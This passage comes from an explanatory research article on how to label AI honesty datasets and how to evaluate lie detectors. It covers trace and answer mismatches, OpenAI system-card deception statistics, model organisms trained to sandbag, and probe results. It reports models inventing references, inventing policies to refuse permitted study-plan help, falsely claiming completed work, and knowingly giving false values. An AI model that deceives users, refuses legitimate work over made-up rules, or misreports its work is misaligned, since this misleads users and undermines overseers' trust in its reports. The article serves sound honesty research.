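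Requests for a wrong answer are much simpler. A teacher writing a multiple-choice test might ask for a plausible wrong value for 487 × 305 and receive 147,535. The model doesn't intend the teacher to believe it, and nobody has guaranteed that it is true. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. Comparing only S and B would still classify the answer as a lie. Ren and colleagues avoid this by excluding such explicit requests, so researchers who use the comparison also need the exclusion.

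It is harder to say whether a falsehood is a lie when the user wants it for someone else. If a company asks for a press release with a false figure, the model isn't deceiving the company, but the public may believe the figure. MASK counts such text as a lie in some of its examples. On the traditional definition, the answer depends on whether the model is addressing the public or only helping the company to do so.

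### How OpenAI has classified answers that contradict the reasoning

Developers have had to make similar decisions about real outputs. In its September system card for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) described a search for deception in about 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts. GPT-4o read each trace and answer, looking for cases where the model knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. OpenAI (2024) published new figures in its December system card for the full o1 model. The table gives percentages of all responses.

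| Category | September card | December card |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as deceptive | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Intentional hallucination | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Unintentional hallucination | 0.18 | not listed |
| Overconfident answer | 0.02 | not listed |
| Invented policy | not listed | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.22 | 0.04 |

In the September card, "intentional" means that the trace contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was incorrect. This is the same as the untruthfulness condition, and it doesn't establish an intention to deceive. In one example, a user asked for more references about brownies. The model noted in its trace that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and so should write plausible ones, and it replied with invented links.

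OpenAI reported that it found no cases of o1-preview purposely trying to deceive a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request. As with the dress, a lie can have that motive. Invented references only seem to satisfy a request if the user believes they are real, so the brownie answer can reasonably be called a lie. But it isn't a case of correct reasoning with a wrong final answer, because the model never found any real references that it could have given instead.

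Fewer than half of the September flags were for intentional hallucinations. The "other" group included replies that ran out of space and slips in which the model answered an earlier question instead of the latest one. The largest group of December flags came from policies the model had invented. In one case it decided that helping with a university study plan would be cheating, and refused. OpenAI said it didn't consider this deception as such, and withholding help isn't a lie on the traditional definition either.

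The rates are also uncertain because the monitor makes mistakes. It was 92 per cent accurate on a small internal test set, but deception is so rare that even a few false alarms could substantially inflate the measured rate. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest response in 250, false alarms would account for about half of the September total.

By 2025 the definition had changed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, with no mention of belief or intention. Read literally, this could cover a misprint, since a user who sees 148,355 will assume the hidden reasoning reached that number.

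In conversations chosen to represent real use, a monitor using the traces flagged about 4.8 per cent of responses from OpenAI's o3 model and 2.1 per cent of those from gpt-5-thinking as deceptive. On an internal test set, 81 per cent of its flags were correct and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags would be lower in real use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

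These percentages cover far more than answers that contradict a calculation. Many of the behaviours in the card are false claims to have done work. When researchers asked about images they had removed from the prompt, o3 responded deceptively 87 per cent of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9 per cent. Another category is deciding not to cite sources when the instructions require them, even though there were often no relevant sources to cite.

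In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI still tests for the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 card. It also tests for two more: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A model can do either without stating something it believes is false.

However, some false answers are deliberate. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 knowingly reported false values in a minority of test runs.

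## How to label these outputs in an honesty dataset

Researchers train and test lie detectors on honesty datasets, which are collections of model outputs labelled honest or dishonest. A program can easily find mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer by comparing two values, but some of these mismatches are slips rather than lies. Labelling them all as lies can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

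### What goes wrong if every mismatch counts as a lie

Suppose researchers give a model 10,000 multiplication problems in a neutral condition and another 10,000 with an incentive to answer falsely. They find 120 mismatches in the neutral condition and 500 with the incentive, and they label all 500 as lies. If slips are equally common in both conditions, about 120 of the 500 (24 per cent) are slips and about 380 are lies.

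Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of slips. It will flag 361 of the 380 lies and 6 of the 120 slips, 367 outputs in all. Measured against the labels, it seems to catch only 73.4 per cent of lies, so the researchers would conclude that it misses more than a quarter of them instead of 5 per cent.

A program that flagged every mismatch would score 100 per cent on the same 500 outputs, although it can't distinguish a lie from a slip. Researchers who used this dataset to choose between the two detectors would pick the wrong one.

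The example assumes that slips are equally common in both conditions, which may be false. A prompt with an incentive is usually longer and often contains an extra number, such as the total that somebody would prefer. Small models tend to copy a recently stated value, so the extra number could cause slips that the neutral prompt would not. But a model might check its work more carefully if the prompt describes high stakes. The table shows how much the results change if slips are half or twice as common with the incentive.

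| Slips among the 500 | Lies among the 500 | Share of supposed lies that are slips (%) | Lies the detector seems to catch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 440 | 12 | 84.2 |
| 120 | 380 | 24 | 73.4 |
| 240 | 260 | 48 | 51.8 |

A third condition would give a better estimate if it kept the same story and tempting number but made the true answer the advantageous one. The model would then have nothing to gain from a false answer, so any mismatches would be accidents that occur with that kind of text.

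Even with a perfect estimate, the researchers would know only how many of the 500 are slips, not which ones. To label individual outputs, they need evidence about each one.

### Why deception labels are hard to secure

Removing the slips doesn't guarantee that the other 380 outputs are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception detector, because labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants. They focus mainly on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome.

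Labelling is difficult partly because deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues count only the poker player's behaviour as clearly strategic, since the dog may just have learned that whining gets it outside. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

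A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player. The same may be true of a model that changes its answer whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" Researchers could test this the same way, by varying what the user already knows.

Role play also makes outputs hard to label. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as if it were writing a story. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

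When several Google models were asked whether prompts were likely to occur in real use, all except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real products. The models may have detected that the MASK prompts were artificial only when asked about them, not when they first responded. The same doubt would apply to an arithmetic dataset that told the model to play a dishonest accountant.

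A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept that identity under normal questioning and gave it up only when faced with strong evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's training). But after a MASK scenario, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity when told it could stop role-playing. The researchers suggest that Gemini came to believe the plausible claim that it was Qwen, but only acted out the implausible one in the MASK scenario. Likewise, a model that reads in its prompt that an auditor has confirmed a total of 147,535 might believe that figure when it repeats it.

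Smith and colleagues considered whether researchers could avoid some of these problems by looking for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. This category is broader than strategic deception, since a model can say something it knows is false without trying to mislead anyone. Known falsehoods are easier to produce in experiments, and a detector for them could still help catch deception. For example, researchers could question a model about its earlier conduct and check whether it believed its own replies.

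But labelling known falsehoods has the same difficulties. A trained reflex can produce a false sentence that has little to do with the model's beliefs, it isn't clear whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood, and the prompt may have changed what the model believes. The label also leaves out deception through true but misleading statements.

A label based on only one statement can miss a lie elsewhere in the reply. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents there. The model admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details, such as the involvement of a pest control company. MASK's procedure marked the response as honest because it checks only what the reply says about the staff's awareness. A judge that read the whole conversation called it deceptive, and when Smith and colleagues read the examples, they often agreed with that judge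 over MASK's labels. A label for 487 × 305 should therefore specify that it covers only the product, because a reply could correctly give 148,535 and still falsely claim to have used a calculator.

Smith and colleagues accept that a written plan to deceive in the trace is usually enough to label a current model's output as deceptive. But if researchers rely on written plans alone, they will label all deception without one as honest. They also won't know whether a detector has learned to recognise deception or just the language of scheming.

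Smith and colleagues point out that people often reveal what they believe by what they do, while a model in a plain conversation only produces text. If it writes 148,535 in one place and 147,535 in another, it isn't obvious which number it believes. They suggest studying models that can act. If a model with access to a payment system paid a supplier 148,535 and then reported a cost of 147,535, the payment would be good evidence that it believed the cost was 148,535.

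### Verifying the belief first

Smith and colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by training known beliefs into models, but concluded that researchers would still need to check whether the training had worked. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the AI Security Institute took up this problem in *Did you lie?* They count a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false when making it, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

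Researchers often test lie detectors on "model organisms", which are models they have trained to behave badly. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still know that it isn't, but it may also have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Both good and bad detector results on these models are therefore hard to interpret.

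Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One, the Maths Sandbagger, closely resembles version D. They instructed a model to solve maths questions like an expert and, if the question was in English, to choose a plausible mistake and work it into the reply. They then had another model make small edits to the responses, and trained the original model on the edited responses without the instructions.

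They then discarded any output whose trace showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The training examples included traces, so a model could have learned to write such traces without holding the belief. To check for this, they also tried questions unlike those in the training data. On 94 per cent of new maths questions, the Maths Sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming. Other organisms had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They showed the intended belief in 60 or 78 per cent of new situations, depending on the base model. These situations included translations into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

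Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence for a belief into three types. Behavioural evidence is what the model writes or does, in the same conversation or elsewhere. Internal evidence comes from the activity inside the model. Instillation evidence comes from what the researchers put in the prompt or the training data. They don't claim that any of these is enough by itself, but they make three recommendations about behavioural evidence:

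- Avoid cases where the false statement may be a reflex. This probably rules out most models trained to perform badly unless they receive a password.
- If there is doubt, check that the belief persists in several contexts.
- Don't change the belief while testing for it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but including part of the answer may not be.

In the multiplication example, starting the reply with "The answer is 148," would give away half the digits. If the model then completed the number correctly, the researchers would learn little about what it believed.

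Verification also unavoidably limits a dataset to lies that some method can expose, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A detector that does well on such a dataset may still fail on lies that leave less evidence.

A looser standard of evidence can cause slips to be labelled as lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled for "knowing falsehoods". They accept clear evidence in the preceding text, including the model's reasoning, as proof of what the model believed. If a model's reasoning reaches 148,535 and its answer misprints this as 148,355, the reasoning could count as proof that the model believed the first figure, and the slip would be labelled a knowing falsehood. The researchers estimate that 0.74 per cent of their labels are wrong, but they checked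 the labels against another model's judgements under a similar definition, so the check would probably miss this kind of error. Few examples can have been affected, though, because only 5.5 per cent of the transcripts contain any reasoning.

### How detectors performed on verified lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. A language-model judge read the whole conversation, including the trace, and judged whether the model had lied. The Apollo probe classified the model's internal activity while it produced its reply. The Did-You-Lie probe classified that activity while the model answered a question about whether it had just lied. The fourth detector used the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions.

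They first tried the detectors on trivia questions, with prompts that told or encouraged models to lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable of the 31 models. The table compares three of the detectors on these prompted lies and on the trained organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

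| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but the probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, so the threshold must be part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary replies, which evidently didn't suit the trained organisms.

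The judge that read the traces did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly an artefact, because they had kept only lies whose traces revealed the model's belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other methods.

The judge might also confuse a slip with a lie. Under its instructions, any inconsistency between the reasoning and the stated answer counts as evidence of what the model believes. Honest errors and evasions don't count as lies, but the instructions don't mention misprints. A judge that followed them could easily call version A a lie.

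Wrong answer keys cause labelling errors too. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. Its labels were based on the idea that a model is probably lying if it answers correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the user seems dangerous. A model that reviewed the answer key disagreed with it on 13 per cent of the examples labelled honest and 34 per cent of those labelled lies. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers. Arithmetic datasets can avoid this problem because a program can compute the key.

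### A labelling procedure

Researchers should apply the following steps to each apparent mismatch between the trace and the answer. They should also apply them to a random sample of outputs where the two agree, since a model can alter its reasoning to fit a false answer.

1. **Check the extraction.** Read the full reply and confirm that the recorded number is the one the model gave as its answer.
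2. **Find the trace conclusion.** Hide the final answer and apply the rule for wavering traces. Record a value, "undetermined" or "no conclusion".
3. **Resample.** Keep the question and the trace fixed, and generate the answer line 20 more times at the original temperature. Then generate 20 complete new responses to the same prompt.
4. **Re-elicit.** Remove the original answer, show the model its finished trace and ask for the answer again, without supplying any of the digits.
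5. **Compare with the neutral condition.** Remove the incentive and ask the question in several wordings, each time in a new conversation. Record how often the model gives each value.
6. **Look for a stated aim.** Search the trace for a plan to give a false answer. If there is one, delete it and repeat the fourth step.

The first two steps come first because they take little effort and are often enough to classify the output. They remove grading errors (version E) and identify incomplete derivations (B) and revisions (C). The search for an aim comes last because seeing a plan to deceive may make it harder for a reader to judge the rest of the evidence fairly.

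If a wrong answer appears in 18 of 20 new answer lines, something in the prompt, the trace or the model's training makes it likely, so it isn't just an unlucky draw. If it never reappears, a slip is more likely. But 20 samples can't measure a rare error precisely. A slip with a 3 per cent chance of occurring would be absent from all 20 about 54 per cent of the time.

An answer that changes on resampling may still be a lie. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) resampled answers to moral dilemmas and reworded the questions, and it describes deceptive answers as unusually fragile. Answers to sums may behave differently, but instability alone shouldn't determine the label.

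Researchers can label an output as a slip if it shows all the usual signs. A lie is the better explanation if the model repeats the false value under the incentive, consistently gives the correct value in the neutral condition, and stops giving the false value when researchers delete its plan. Many outputs will fit neither description, and researchers should label those as unresolved.

A reasoning trace that states no plan to deceive doesn't prove that the answer is honest. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) examines traces from two Qwen3 models that had answered ordinary questions falsely, such as whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The traces contained made-up facts but no stated intention to deceive. Some of these answers could also be plain errors. In one case, the model claimed to have checked every path when it had failed to follow the full list of names.

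Asking the model whether it lied isn't a reliable substitute for these tests, because a confession from some models is weak evidence of a lie. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. The model falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions for each behaviour, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models.

### Separate fields for separate evidence

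Different research groups could give the same output opposite labels. Version A could count as a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition. But *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge that an accidental mismatch between reasoning and answer isn't deceptive. A detector trained on a combination of datasets built on these two rules would be given contradictory labels for misprints.

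Six separate fields would avoid this. The table shows their values for the five versions of 487 × 305, assuming that the model consistently answers 148,535 in the neutral condition and that, in version D, it gives the right answer once researchers delete its plan.

| Field | A: misprint | B: sum left undone | C: revision | D: stated plan | E: grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | No | No | No | No | Yes |
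| Trace conclusion correct | Yes | No conclusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace and answer agree | No | Not applicable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evidence of belief | 148,535, from trace and neutral answers | 148,535, from neutral answers only | Conflicting: 148,535 from neutral answers, 147,535 from trace | 148,535, from trace and neutral answers | 148,535, from trace and neutral answers |
| Evidence of intent | None found | None found | None found | Stated plan, and a correct answer without it | None found |
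| Suspected cause | Slip in copying | Error in the final addition | Faulty recheck | Plan to mislead | Program read the wrong number |

Agreement between the trace and the answer needs its own field because the fields for whether each is correct don't always determine it. If the trace concludes 147,535 and the answer is 151,535, both are wrong, but they disagree.

The belief field should record the value and where the evidence for it came from. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) grades 41 datasets on human lying by how well researchers could establish the truth behind their labels. The truth is clear and verifiable in only 7 of them, and clear but unverifiable in 22. Grades like these let researchers who need very reliable labels select only those.

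"None found" in the intent field means only that the tests turned up nothing. Asad and colleagues' instructions likewise define a verdict of "none" as insufficient evidence of deception, not proof that a response is honest. Their judge also records, separately from the verdict, who originated the misleading content and whether the model endorsed it. But their analyses use only a yes-or-no label, which groups unproven cases with clearly innocent ones.

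The suspected cause is a judgement based on the other five fields. A later researcher who disagrees can change it without repeating the tests if the dataset also includes the original prompt, the trace, the reply and the new samples.

### Four conventions and what they suit

Researchers who train or score a detector usually need a single label. They can derive it from the fields, but they have to choose a rule for mismatches. The best rule depends on what the dataset is for.

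Labeling every mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer as dishonest has advantages. The rule requires no guesses about beliefs or intentions, and it catches models that lie without writing down their plan. It also reflects the effect on the user, who gets a wrong answer whether the model slipped or lied. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) includes a similar check, in which a judge answers yes or no when asked whether the reasoning leads naturally to the final answer. A dataset that labeled every "no" as dishonest would follow this convention.

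The rule works well for choosing which outputs people should review. In the invented example, reviewers would read 500 of the 10,000 outputs produced with an incentive, and about three-quarters of those 500 would be lies. The rule also works for measuring how far users can rely on a trace, although "inconsistent" would be a more accurate label than "dishonest". It is a poor basis for testing lie detectors because it includes slips and misses lies where the model has changed its reasoning to match the answer.

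Requiring evidence of intent is fairer to the model and closer to the traditional definition of lying. Asad and colleagues' judge has to identify who would be misled, what false belief the response would create and what evidence suggests that this was deliberate, so a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer isn't enough. The judge agreed well with people on which responses were deceptive, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that were correct and the share of deceptive responses caught.

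This convention suits estimates of the minimum rate of lying and public claims that a particular model lied, where a false accusation would be harmful. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a model that stopped writing down its plans would appear more honest.

It can also make a good detector look bad. If only 250 of the 380 lies in the invented example come with a stated plan, the other 130 lies and the 120 slips would count as honest. The same detector would flag about 124 of those 130 lies and 6 of the slips. It would seem to raise false alarms on 52 per cent of the mismatches labelled honest, although nearly all of those alarms would be correct.

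Leaving out doubtful cases is often best when training a detector, since a smaller set of reliable labels may be more useful than a larger set with many errors. Cooney and colleagues did something similar when they discarded outputs with no clear sign of the hidden belief. But researchers should exclude only the unresolved cases, because leaving out all 500 mismatches would also discard the 380 lies.

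Excluding doubtful cases makes a dataset easier than real use, where a detector has to classify them too. A high score on the remaining cases would be weak evidence that the detector would classify the excluded ones correctly. The dataset is also unsuitable for estimating how often a model lies, unless the researchers report how many outputs they removed from each condition.

Keeping slips as difficult honest examples is best for testing whether a detector responds to lying or just to inconsistency. "Not a lie" would be more precise than "honest", because a model that prints 148,355 by mistake doesn't believe that number either. The neutral condition is the natural source of these examples, since the model has no incentive to lie there, but each one should still go through the labelling procedure.

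Mislabelling lies as slips does more harm in training than in testing. A detector trained on those labels will learn to ignore lies of that kind, whereas a few wrong labels in a test set only distort the score. A small test set also gives an imprecise result. If the 120 neutral mismatches are all slips and a detector flags 6 of them, its true false alarm rate on slips could be from about 2 to 10 per cent. Even so, 120 examples are enough to identify a program that flags every mismatch, because it would be wrong about all of them.
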